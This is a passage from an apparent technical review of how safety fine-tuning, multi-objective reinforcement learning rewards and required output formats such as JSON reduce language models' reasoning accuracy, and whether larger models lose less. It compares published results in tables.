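Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this damage in *Safety Tax*, using three 32-billion-parameter reasoning models built on the same Qwen model. They fine-tuned each model for five passes over 1,000 harmful requests with safe replies. They used two datasets: DirectRefusal, which has a short, fixed piece of reasoning followed by a refusal, and SafeChain, which has long reasoning written by another model. The table shows accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and, in parentheses, the share of harmful requests that got a harmful answer.

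| Stage of training | s1.1-32B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | LIMO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.4% (16.7%) | 40.4% (16.7%) | 40.4% (16.7%) |
| After reasoning training | 58.6% (60.4%) | 55.6% (50.7%) | 49.5% (29.5%) |
| Then SafeChain | 51.5% (30.8%) | 54.6% (42.1%) | 41.4% (30.5%) |
| Then DirectRefusal | 35.4% (0.8%) | 40.4% (6.3%) | 34.9% (1.2%) |

DirectRefusal made the models much safer but removed all the accuracy that reasoning training had added. For s1.1-32B, average accuracy on GPQA and two math tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, well below the 40.8% it had before reasoning training. SafeChain reduced accuracy less but also improved safety less. LIMO-32B lost 8 points of accuracy after training on SafeChain without becoming any safer.

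The small differences in the table mean little, because GPQA has only 198 questions. The DeepSeek model's 1-point loss amounts to two questions. The large losses are well beyond the sampling error expected from a test of this size.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the trade-off may be unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. But a model trained on a thousand safety examples that contain almost no reasoning may also learn to reason less on other tasks. The resulting loss in math accuracy would then come from the examples, and wouldn't show that the model is too small to be both safe and good at math.

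A smaller model from the same series gives a rough idea of the effect of size. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, used DirectRefusal on s1.1-7B with the same learning rate and number of passes through the data.

| Accuracy before and after DirectRefusal | s1.1-7B | s1.1-32B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500, a set of math problems | 81.4% → 10.2% | 91.6% → 48.8% |
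| GPQA | 39.9% → 25.8% | 58.6% → 35.4% |

On MATH500, the larger model lost 43 points and the smaller one 71. On GPQA, the larger model lost more points, 23 against 14, but the smaller model had less to lose because it started closer to the 25% that guessing gives. The smaller model lost about 95% of its accuracy above guessing, and the larger one 69%. Greater size therefore seems to have reduced the relative loss on both tests, though even the larger model lost far more accuracy than most users would accept. The two groups evaluated their models differently, so the exact differences are unreliable.

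### Averaging old and new parameters

An older remedy for forgetting keeps the training as it is and changes the model afterwards. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, trained OpenLLaMA-3B on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. As its preference score rose, its translation and reading comprehension got worse. They then averaged each parameter's values from before and after this training:

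new value = (1 − α) × value before + α × value after

Averaging gives the original model when α is 0 and the fully trained one when α is 1. For a given preference score, it generally preserved more of the model's other abilities than stopping training early, penalizing large changes or training only a small add-on. Choosing a separate α for different groups of layers improved this balance further, and Lin and colleagues extended this method to Mistral-7B.

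They also tried mixing old pretraining text into the new training. Even with four times as much of it as preference data, this did worse than averaging on two of three benchmarks. That looks at odds with the large benefit Bethune and colleagues found from a 1% share. But Bethune and colleagues measured loss on general text, while Lin and colleagues tested particular skills, which a small sample of pretraining text may not cover. (InstructGPT recovered much of its reading comprehension with a similar remedy.)

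Later work is less favorable to averaging. Thede and colleagues found that moving a model's parameters back toward their original values reduced forgetting, but the model also lost some of what it had learned about law. Harmon (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, counted questions that models answered correctly before training and incorrectly after it, and found that merging models didn't reliably reduce forgetting. For the tutoring service, averaging would probably restore some of the model's algebra but make Professor Ada less convincing.

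### Better safety data and rewards

The 2026 remedies for reasoning models change what safety training teaches, and they recover much more of the lost accuracy. Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B rewrite the reasoning and answers in its safety data in its own words. They kept the original wherever a rewrite rambled or commented on the task, then fine-tuned the model as before. Average accuracy covers four tests of reasoning and knowledge, and the safety score is the share of safe replies on three sets of harmful requests.

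| s1.1-7B | Average accuracy | Safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 57.8% | 38.3% |
| Original DirectRefusal data | 18.5% | 99.5% |
| Rewritten DirectRefusal data | 48.7% | 96.3% |

Rewriting reduced the accuracy loss from 39 points to 9 without adding parameters, so at least three-quarters of the original loss came from the method. The model also became slightly less safe, which may account for a little of the recovery. Rewriting raised average accuracy by only 3.4 points with another dataset, STAR-1, whose examples already contained careful reasoning about safety policies.

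Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, suggest why a model's own wording helps. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on math, science and tool use, either with example answers or with reinforcement learning, in which the model practiced on its own answers. When both methods reached similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning damaged old skills much less. How much a model forgot depended closely on how far its answers to the new task had moved from its original ones. In a small image-recognition experiment, training on example answers chosen to minimize this shift caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Safety examples in the model's own words should also require a smaller shift.

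Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, changed the reward instead. Their reinforcement learning gives separate scores for recognizing a harmful request, avoiding harmful content, keeping the answer consistent with the reasoning, and offering useful alternatives. It mixes safety problems with math, code and general questions. At each step, the method calculates one change to the parameters that would improve safety, s, and another that would improve reasoning, r. If the two conflict, it removes the conflicting part of the safety change:

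s′ = s − ((s·r) / (r·r))·r, when s·r is negative

The corrected change, s′, no longer works directly against reasoning. This guarantee holds only approximately, for small steps, and for the kinds of reasoning problems in the training data.

Sun and colleagues compared this method with others on models of 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. The table shows the average accuracy lost on five tests of math, coding and knowledge, so a negative number is a gain. STAR-1 is fine-tuning on the STAR-1 dataset, Alpha-Align is another form of reinforcement learning for safety, and the single-reward method scores each response only as safe or unsafe.

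| Accuracy points lost | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| STAR-1 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Alpha-Align | 2.0 | 5.5 | 9.0 |
| Single reward (GRPO) | 1.7 | 3.7 | 0.9 |
| SAVeR² | −1.5 | 0.7 | −0.5 |

The effect of size depends on the method. Alpha-Align's accuracy loss grows from 4% of the starting accuracy in the smallest model to 12% in the largest, so higher starting scores don't fully explain the growth. The single-reward method loses the most accuracy at 7 billion parameters and the least at 14 billion. If the loss came mainly from a lack of capacity, it should have fallen with size under every method.

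Differences of less than a point in the table could be noise. One of the five tests, AIME24, has only 30 problems, so one extra mistake on it lowers the average by about 0.7 points. The averages also obscure some losses on individual tests. With SAVeR², the 7-billion-parameter model's score on one coding test fell by 6 points, and the 14-billion-parameter model lost 3 points on MMLU, the test of broad knowledge. When Sun and colleagues applied the method to the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%.

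## Experiments that train for several objectives at once

Safety training that comes after reasoning training can damage the reasoning. A developer can instead reward correct answers and the desired behavior in the same training run, so that the model is rewarded for accuracy throughout. The model may still get worse at one objective while improving at another, which researchers call cross-objective interference. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, tested for it in nine models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Whether a model lost accuracy depended more on the model generation than on its size.

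### One score from several rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a single score for each answer, so developers usually add up the rewards with weights:

s = λ₁r₁ + λ₂r₂ + λ₃r₃

Suppose r₁ is 1 for a correct answer, r₂ is 1 for a clear one and r₃ is 1 for a short one, and each is otherwise 0. With equal weights, a correct answer that is long and messy scores 1/3, while a wrong answer that is clear and short scores 2/3. The model writes several answers to each question, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

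Lu and Jiang derive a rule for which objectives improve in a single training step. They consider the step that raises the average score the most, minus a penalty for moving away from the current model. This step multiplies each answer's probability by e^(ηs), where η is the step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. If η is small,

new probability ≈ old probability × (1 + η × (s − average s))

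Averaging any one reward r over the new probabilities gives the covariance law:

change in average r ≈ η × Cov(r, s)

The covariance is positive if answers with higher scores also tend to earn more of reward r. Accuracy therefore rises, to a first approximation, only if correct answers tend to have above-average scores. With a weighted sum, its covariance has three parts:

Cov(r₁, s) = λ₁Var(r₁) + λ₂Cov(r₁, r₂) + λ₃Cov(r₁, r₃)

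The first part can't be negative. Accuracy falls when correct answers are so much less clear or so much longer than wrong ones that the other two parts outweigh the first.

### Two answers, then three

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a question, the long correct one and the short wrong one, and gives each half the time. The covariance of accuracy with the score is

0.5 × 0.5 × (1 − 0) × (1/3 − 2/3) = −0.083

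With a step size of 0.3, accuracy falls from 50% to 47.5% after one step, 27% after 10, and 5% after 30. Meanwhile, the average score rises from 0.50 to 0.65, so a developer who watched only the score would think training was going well. Giving accuracy more than half of the total weight would reverse the outcome.

A third answer that is correct, clear and short would score 1. If the model initially gives this answer 10% of the time and splits the rest evenly between the other two, accuracy falls from 55% to about 49%, then rises to 82% after 30 steps as the best answer replaces the others. If it initially gives the best answer 40% of the time, accuracy rises from the first step. The same rewards and weights can therefore lower one model's accuracy at first and raise another's.

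### Accuracy, clarity and brevity

Lu and Jiang compared nine algorithms for combining objectives. Five work on the rewards, and four work on the parameter changes computed for each objective. The simplest, Linear, keeps the objectives' weights equal throughout training. Another, Dynamic, shifts weight toward objectives on which the model still has more to learn. The six datasets cover math, code, summarization, safety and following instructions.

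The main tests used the competition problems in MATH-500. An answer counted as clear if it put the result in a box and showed its steps. It counted as concise if it was shorter than the model's average answer so far in training. That average falls as answers get shorter, so the pressure to be brief continues. The table shows the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model.

| Trained for | Accuracy | Clear answers | Average length in tokens |
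|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2.0% | 3.0% | 989 |
| Accuracy only | 53.5% | 89.3% | 505 |
| Clarity only | 13.4% | 94.8% | 1,020 |
| Conciseness only | 0% | 0% | 2 |
| All three (Linear) | 35.9% | 99.2% | 113 |

Training for clarity and conciseness as well as accuracy lowered accuracy by 17.6 points, a third of what the model reached when trained for accuracy alone. Unstable training explains only part of this drop. In the accuracy-only runs, accuracy fell 5.9 points from its peak, and in the joint runs it fell 14.1 points. The test set has only 100 problems, but the gap is much larger than the variation between repeated runs.

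The 17.6-point drop is a kind of joint penalty, but it comes from training instead of a prompt. Lu and Jiang didn't train for accuracy with just one of the other objectives, so the experiment can't provide an interaction term. Brevity probably caused most of the drop, because training for accuracy alone already made 89% of answers clear. An answer of 113 tokens leaves little room for working, so the model is limited more by computation per answer than by its number of parameters.

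The same model did better on GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems. Its accuracy peaked at 90% and ended at 85% in joint training. Easier problems need less working, which left the model more room to meet the other objectives.

Brevity also reduced performance outside math. In the instruction-tuned version of the model, the share of programs that passed their tests fell from 56.5% to 42.4% as the average program shrank from 73 tokens to 19. Summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and their overlap with the content of a reference summary fell from 24.1% to 5.4%. The safety dataset showed no interference, but this is not evidence that a safe tone has no downside. The harmlessness score started at 99.9% because the classifier looked for toxic language, not for help with dangerous requests.

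### Testing the law

The covariance law correctly predicted one decline, in helpfulness. On a dataset of instructions, the helpfulness reward counted words, up to 150, so it conflicted with the brevity reward. Under Linear, the helpfulness reward's covariance with the combined score was negative on 42% of the training prompts. Helpfulness fell 4 points over training, while the share of instructions the model followed rose 19 points.

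But accuracy on MATH-500 fell from its peak even though its covariance was negative on fewer than 1% of prompts. Lu and Jiang's explanation is that the law covers only one small step and treats the answers to each prompt as separately adjustable. A real model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to be brief on one problem can shorten its answers to all of them.

Measurements taken before training can still help a developer predict which objectives will conflict. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) paired helpfulness with other objectives and measured how often the two ranked a pair of answers differently. For helpfulness and correctness, the rankings differed 3% of the time, and both objectives improved at every weighting. For helpfulness and concision, they differed 77% of the time, and training improved one while worsening the other.

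### Qwen2.5 and Qwen3

On MATH-500, Lu and Jiang tested the nine algorithms and one of their own on three small models. Interference appeared in 19 of the 30 runs, 18 of them on the two versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B. Qwen3-1.7B, from the next generation of the series, improved on all three objectives under eight of the ten algorithms. It fell 20 points from its peak under Linear, and one algorithm failed to train it. A second reinforcement learning method produced a similar split between the generations.

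More parameters didn't rescue Qwen2.5. The table shows its accuracy at its peak and near the end of training.

| Qwen2.5 base model | Linear | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 51% → 36% | 50% → 36% |
| 7 billion parameters | 66% → 31% | 67% → 51% |

Under Linear, the larger model lost more accuracy, both in points and in relative terms, although its results varied widely between runs. Under Dynamic, the two sizes lost about the same amount. If g were about 0.4, as the work on superposition suggests, the larger model would have lost only a little over half as much accuracy as the smaller one.

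Qwen3-8B, by contrast, rose from 31% to 80% under Dynamic. On a separate set of algebra problems, it rose from 49% to 95% under Linear. Two models of the same size from other developers declined, Llama 3.1 8B from 50% to 38% and Ministral 8B from 74% to 51%.

In this range, a model's generation predicts interference better than its parameter count does. Moving from Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 at nearly the same size usually turned a loss into a gain, while making Qwen2.5 almost five times larger did not. But the change in generation includes every difference between the two series, possibly including more training compute, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of scale measured by compute.

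The conciseness constraint was also less strict for Qwen3. Qwen3-8B's answers shrank from about 1,900 tokens to 650, while those of the other models at 7 and 8 billion parameters shrank to about 100. The conciseness reward compares a model's answers only with its own past answers, so Qwen3-8B could earn it and still have room for reasoning. When Linear shortened Qwen3-1.7B's answers to about 210 tokens, that model lost accuracy too. A fairer comparison would hold every model's answers to the same length.

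The study includes no models above 8 billion parameters, so it provides little evidence about larger ones. A much larger model might solve these problems in so few tokens that the limit hardly matters. Most of the results at 7 and 8 billion parameters come from single runs with one algorithm. None of those models has an accuracy-only run for comparison, so it isn't clear how much of their loss came from the added objectives.

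### Why the same training might suit one model and not another

Lu and Jiang offer a geometric explanation for the difference between models. Imagine the average score as a landscape over all possible parameter settings, with training as a climb. The climb can stall wherever the ground is flat. It can't stall below the summit if the landscape satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition for some positive μ:

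½ × slope² ≥ μ × (best possible score − current score)

They derive a value for μ:

μ = (1/2B) × (odds × s* × γ − 2Bσ_max)

Here "odds" means the odds that the model gives the best answer, s* is that answer's score and B is a limit on all scores. γ is larger when the parameter changes that favor each token of the answer reinforce one another. σ_max is the most that a parameter change of a given size can move the model's raw token scores. A model that already gives the best answer half the time has odds of 1, while one that gives it 1% of the time has odds of 0.01, so training pushes it toward that answer far more weakly. The three-answer example works in a similar way. Perhaps Qwen3 can produce more short, correct solutions before this training starts.

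This remains a conjecture, because calculating the terms in γ for a modern model takes too much compute. The formula also can't give a positive μ under the paper's assumptions. One assumption is that no token has a probability above 1 − ε, so an answer of L tokens has odds of at most 1/(Lε), and γ is at most about √L × ε × σ_min, where σ_min is the smallest counterpart of σ_max. The product of the odds, γ and s* is then at most about Bσ_min/√L, which is always less than 2Bσ_max. So there is no model for which the theorem guarantees that training will succeed, though the factors in it may still matter.

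Even if the landscape had no flat spots, the objectives could still interfere with each other. Accuracy can fall while the combined score rises to its maximum, as in the two-answer example.

### Raising the weight of a neglected objective

Lu and Jiang's remedy, COVER, tracks a running average of each reward's covariance with the weight that training puts on each answer. If the average is below a target, COVER raises that objective's weight:

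new weight = old weight × e^(rate × shortfall)

It never lowers a weight directly, and if every objective meets its target, training continues as in Linear.

COVER raised the final accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH-500 from 35.8% to 43.5% at the highest target tested, closing less than half of the gap to training for accuracy alone. Accuracy's share of the total weight grew from 33% to 74%, and answers grew from 116 to 189 tokens, so part of the gain came from putting less weight on brevity. Targets of 0.15 or lower made no clear difference. On programming, COVER reduced the drop in the pass rate from 14.1 points to 9.0, again with less concise answers.

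COVER did not help the collapsing summaries. They lost nearly half of their overlap with the reference within ten steps, and by then COVER had raised that objective's share of the weight only from 33% to 35%.

Results were also erratic on Qwen2.5-7B, where the target that worked best on the small model gave an average drop of 49 points, compared with 36 for Linear. A target a quarter as high reduced the drop to 19 points. A developer who reuses a target tuned on a small model could therefore make a larger model worse.

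### Other studies that compare models

An earlier study that shares two authors with this one found the same contrast among models of about the same size. In *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025) could improve Qwen3-8B on accuracy, clarity and length together, but Ministral 8B and Llama 3.1 8B consistently lost accuracy as their answers shortened. They suspect that either pretraining had left these two models little room for improvement or the models lacked capacity. If capacity was the cause, parameter count is a poor measure of it, since all three models have about 8 billion parameters.

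Which model family does well can depend on the objectives, and Qwen2.5 isn't prone to interference on every task. *MO-GRPO* (2025) trained models to translate English into Japanese that is both accurate and easy to read. Under standard training, Qwen2.5-7B's translations became more readable with no loss of quality, while Llama 3 8B's lost quality.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) compared two model sizes more directly in *GDPO*. They trained reasoning models to be accurate and to stay within 4,000 tokens, the same limit for every model. The usual method, GRPO, adds the rewards and then rescales the totals within each group of answers. In a group of two answers, totals of 0 and 1 become −0.71 and 0.71, and so do totals of 0 and 2, so an answer that meets both requirements gets no more credit than one that meets only one. GDPO rescales each reward separately before adding them, so totals of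 0 and 2 become −1.41 and 1.41.

| Accuracy on AIME, a math competition | DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1 7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 29.8% | 55.4% | 63.7% |
| After GRPO | 23.1% | 50.2% | 54.6% |
| After GDPO | 29.4% | 53.1% | 56.9% |

With GRPO, the larger DeepSeek model lost slightly less accuracy than the smaller one, 5.2 points against 6.7, and much less as a share of its starting accuracy. It also kept to the limit more often, so its smaller loss didn't come from ignoring the limit. With GDPO, the larger model lost more, 2.3 points against 0.4. Qwen3 lost the most under both methods, so the newer generation had no advantage here.

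These losses are measured against the models before training, and there was no accuracy-only run as a control. Training on 40,000 math problems could have hidden some of the accuracy loss from the length limit, and accuracy did rise on most of the easier tests. A change to the reward mattered more than model size. When the 7-billion-parameter model was given the length reward only for correct answers, GDPO raised its AIME accuracy to 57.7%, above its level before training, but 12.3% of its answers exceeded the limit, up from 0.2%.

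Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *GD²PO*, come closest to measuring how much accuracy models of several sizes lose when one more objective is added. They trained models to call software tools, first with rewards for correct calls and longer reasoning, then with a third reward for using the required output format. Their own method discards answers on which the rewards strongly disagree. The table shows how many points of accuracy the models lost when the format reward was present; negative numbers are gains.

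| Accuracy points lost | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 3.7 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| GDPO | −4.5 | 1.1 | −5.3 |
| GD²PO, milder filter | −3.7 | 1.4 | −4.0 |

Only the GRPO row appears to show a penalty that shrinks as parameter count grows. Even there, the smallest model's 3.7-point loss has a standard error of about 3.8 points, and the largest model comes from a different family. With GDPO, the format reward raised Llama's accuracy by about four standard errors, so learning a format can help a model answer correctly.

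## Experiments that require a set output format

Training with a format reward improved some models' answers, but most services ask for the format in the prompt. In experiments with such prompts, the accuracy loss from formatting falls sharply as models grow to about 4 billion parameters, but shows no steady decline above that. Training, the length of the required format, and the chance to reason before formatting often matter more than model size. Almost all of these experiments add only a format, so they don't measure the combined loss from several constraints.

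### The first measurements

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested five models on replies in plain text and in three machine-readable formats, JSON, XML and YAML. On reasoning tasks, stricter format requirements generally lowered accuracy more. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, averaged over several prompt wordings. A schema lists the fields a reply must contain, here one for the reasoning and one for the answer.

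| Accuracy on GSM8K | Plain text | JSON, no schema | JSON with schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 89.3% | 89.7% | 89.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 86.5% | 87.0% | 23.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.0% | 74.7% | 49.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75.1% | 64.7% | 48.9% |

Some of these losses may come from unreadable output. About 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies and 23% of Llama's contained syntax errors, close to the 63 and 26 points the two models lost. But GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 27 points with almost no such errors, so syntax errors can't explain all of the losses.

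The order of the fields also lowered accuracy. In one task, models had to join the last letters of several names. In JSON mode, a setting that guarantees valid JSON, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer before the reasoning in every reply, so it answered without reasoning first.

JSON did less harm, and sometimes helped, when the model only had to choose from a list. In JSON mode, Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better at picking a diagnosis from 49 diseases. Tam and colleagues suggest that the format prevented errors by limiting the possible answers.

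### Requesting a format and enforcing it

A service can request a format in the prompt and can also enforce it by blocking tokens that would break it. Most of the loss that Lee and colleagues measured came from the request. They tested six open and four commercial models with JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX, using the same prompts with and without blocking. For the open models, they checked 72 combinations of model, test and format. Of these, 39 showed a statistically significant loss or gain, and 36 of the 39 already showed it with the request alone.

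There is a mathematical reason why blocking should do little harm at the end of a reply. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, consider a model that has finished reasoning and only has to write its answer. If the correct answer, Y, fits the required format, then

P(Y with blocking) = P(Y without blocking) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Z₁ to Z_T are the total probabilities that the model gives to permitted tokens at each of the T steps of writing Y. None can be above 1, so blocking forbidden tokens can't make the correct answer less likely. Suppose a model gives a 60% probability to the correct number, 20% to a wrong number and 20% to words that the format forbids. Blocking those words raises the probability of the correct number to 60/80, or 75%.

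The proof holds the reasoning fixed, so it doesn't cover formats that also restrict the reasoning. Enforcing such a format can make some models much less accurate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that requesting JSON reduced the accuracy of three models little or not at all on 200 GSM8K problems. Enforcing JSON reduced accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have about the same number of parameters, so size can't explain the difference between them.

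Enforcement can also make a reply shorter, which is a separate cause of error. *Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) divides the change in accuracy into two parts:

total change = (accuracy when constrained − accuracy when short) + (accuracy when short − accuracy when free)

"Short" means the model has to answer briefly but can use any words. A researcher who compares a free reply with a single enforced token would count any accuracy loss from answering briefly as part of the loss from enforcement.

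### Different sizes of the same model

Lee and colleagues tested two pairs of related open models. The table, calculated from their published results, shows the average number of points lost across the four formats when the prompt requested a format but nothing enforced it. Negative numbers are gains.

| Accuracy points lost | Science (GPQA) | Math (MATH-500) | Logic (ZebraLogic) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
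| SmolLM3 3B | −2.6 | 6.5 | 6.4 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 4.0 | 5.7 | 10.3 | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 5.8 | 5.4 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 4.4 | 4.5 | 1.7 | 3.5 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 2.2 | 4.3 | −3.8 | 0.9 |
| gpt-5-nano | 2.8 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 5.2 |
| gpt-5.4-nano | 1.4 | 1.5 | −10.4 | −2.5 |

In both pairs, the larger model lost less on average, but the details weaken the evidence that size helps. The Qwen3 difference comes from the logic puzzles, and mostly from one of the three LaTeX prompts. The 8B model lost 31 points with that prompt and about 10 with each of the other two. If it had lost 10 with all three, its average loss would be about 6.0 points, almost the same as the larger model's 5.8. Even with the published averages, wrong answers rise by a factor of 1.18 at both sizes, so the larger model has no advantage by that measure.

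The OLMo difference is bigger, but more than half of it also comes from the logic puzzles. In free-form text, 16% of the 32B model's replies to these puzzles were guesses with no reasoning. The set format required a reasoning field, which prevented such guesses, so the format appeared to help. When Lee and colleagues excluded those replies, three of the four gains disappeared or became losses. On math, the two OLMo models lost about the same. The larger model also comes from a later release, so size isn't the only difference.

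SmolLM3 3B lost more than 6 points on each test except the science questions, where its score rose and a floor effect hid any penalty. Its small average loss includes that gain, so it isn't evidence that small models keep their accuracy when a format is required.

Model size may matter more for writing. When the prompt asked for LaTeX, the judged quality of the text fell by 10.1 points for Qwen3 8B and 7.8 for Qwen3 32B, even after the researchers removed the LaTeX commands. The smaller model also lost a larger share of its original score, 20% compared with 14%.

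Nguyen and colleagues tested more model sizes, including much smaller ones. In one condition, the model reasoned in plain text and then gave its answer in JSON. In the other, it wrote both its reasoning and its answer in JSON. Software enforced the JSON in both conditions. The task was to join the last letters of four or eight names. The table shows how accuracy changed when the reasoning moved inside JSON.

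| Reasoning first → reasoning inside JSON | Four names | Eight names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 55.0% → 8.4% | 13.8% → 0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 56.4% → 55.8% | 22.8% → 15.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 72.0% → 75.6% | 39.0% → 34.4% |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 63.0% → 61.6% | 27.2% → 15.1% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 83.6% → 83.8% | 61.0% → 61.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 87.6% → 86.7% | 65.7% → 60.9% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 94.7% → 92.7% | 80.0% → 79.3% |

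On the names task with eight names, larger Qwen3 models lost less accuracy, whether the loss is measured in points, as a share of accuracy, or as a ratio of errors. This is some of the best evidence that adding parameters reduces the accuracy lost to a required format. The loss also fell on GSM8K, from 12.4 points at 1.7 billion parameters to 1.4 at 4 billion and 0.5 at 8 billion. But in Qwen3.5, most of the improvement came between 2 and 4 billion parameters, and the 9B model lost more than the 4B model on both versions of the names task.

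Qwen3 4B lost less than one point of accuracy on the easier version, with four names, but 7 points on the harder version, with eight, which was nearly a third of its accuracy. Someone who tested only the easier version would wrongly conclude that 4 billion parameters were enough to eliminate the loss.

Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, seems to have failed partly because it reasoned less inside JSON. On the four-name task, it wrote an average of 157 tokens when it reasoned first and 73 when it reasoned inside JSON, while Qwen3 8B averaged 138 and 109. A larger model may therefore do better because it keeps working through the problem inside the JSON, not because it has more capacity to represent the syntax.

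### Training can matter more than size

A larger parameter count does not guarantee higher accuracy under a format constraint. On the four-name task, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 53.6% to 1.8% when it had to reason inside JSON, while the much smaller but newer Qwen3.5 2B scored 61.6% in JSON. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar drop in SmolLM3 3B, from 53.6% to 0.2%.

Two OpenAI models show a similar trend. A format request lowered gpt-5-nano's score by an average of 5.2 points but raised the newer gpt-5.4-nano's by 2.5. OpenAI doesn't disclose their sizes, so the newer model could be larger, but the tests suggest that it was also trained differently. Most of the change between the two models came from the logic puzzles, where the newer one reasoned more reliably when it had a template to fill in. Both models lost about the same amount on math.

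The newer model's training also seems to have been narrow. With enforced XML, its accuracy on math fell by 59 points. It wrote fewer tokens and filled fields with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints" instead of doing the calculation. On one XML prompt given to both models, the older model scored 86.7% and the newer one 29.5%. Enforced JSON caused no such problem, so Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on enforced JSON and that this skill didn't carry over to XML. A general gain in capacity should have helped with both formats.

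In *The Hidden Cost of Structure*, Schall and de Melo tested 11 models and found that enforced formats often helped base models but frequently harmed instruction-tuned models on tasks that required them to generate text. Instruction tuning therefore changes how a format affects accuracy, so parameter count can't be the only factor.

### Does headroom protect a model?

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that requiring a set format does little harm when a model has capacity to spare but lowers accuracy on tasks near the limit of its ability. This would explain why Qwen3 4B had trouble only with the longer list of names.

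To test the idea, Fan gave four commercial models 100 of the hardest problems from a competition math set. A short prompt asked them only to think step by step. A JSON prompt of 1,774 characters also required them to restate the problem, classify it, list every known value, name possible mistakes and check each step. Because this extra work could itself lower accuracy, a third prompt served as a control by asking for the same work in ordinary prose. It was 1,280 characters long, so it only roughly matched the JSON prompt in length.

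| Accuracy on hard math | Short prompt | Detailed prose | Detailed JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | — | 44.0% |

With JSON, accuracy fell 36 points for Haiku and 28 for GPT-4o-mini but barely changed for Sonnet. The detailed instructions account for 8 or 9 points of each loss, and the rest appeared only with JSON. On GSM8K, which was easy for all four models, JSON never changed accuracy by more than 4 points. XML had similar effects to JSON on the hard problems, so the losses weren't specific to JSON's brackets and quotation marks.

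Across 16 model-benchmark pairs, Fan also found that models with higher scores on the other benchmarks tended to lose less accuracy when they had to answer in JSON. The correlation was moderate (0.50) and barely statistically significant.

Some results fit the hypothesis poorly. Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same without JSON, so their accuracy doesn't suggest that one had more headroom than the other. GPT-4o started with lower accuracy than GPT-4o-mini and should have lost more, but it lost less than half as much. Anthropic and OpenAI don't disclose these models' sizes, so the experiment can't show whether parameter count caused the differences.

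Fan proposes that Sonnet had more headroom under the test's limit of 2,048 tokens per reply because it reasons more briefly. On the 77 problems that both Claude models solved, Sonnet used a median of 94 tokens and Haiku 665. Haiku reached the limit in 49% of its JSON replies, and nearly all of the cut-off replies were wrong.

When Fan raised the token limit to 8,192, Haiku's accuracy with JSON rose to 84.0%. This was 4.7 points below its score with the short prompt, but higher than the 80.7% it scored with detailed prose under the usual limit. Most of Haiku's loss therefore came from the token limit, which an engineer can change without replacing the model.

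GPT-4o-mini's results are better evidence for the hypothesis. The model never reached the token limit, and a higher limit only raised its accuracy with JSON from 34% to 36%, so it may have had trouble reasoning and producing JSON at the same time.

Sonnet's apparent immunity is less certain. In a later repeat with the same detailed JSON prompt, the most demanding format, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, about 30 points below its earlier results. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic ran the model, not to the format. But Sonnet's scores with simpler prompts stayed stable, so the drop could also be the kind of loss that it should avoid under the hypothesis.

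A small test of the stronger Claude Opus 4.7 also raises doubts. On 133 problems from AIME, the math competition, accuracy fell from 96.2% to 91.0% with JSON. Wrong answers more than doubled, from 5 to 12, because ten problems were solved only without JSON and three only with it. With so few changes, chance could plausibly explain the result (p = 0.092). If the loss is real, it would contradict Fan's practical rule that JSON is safe when a model scores above 90% without it.

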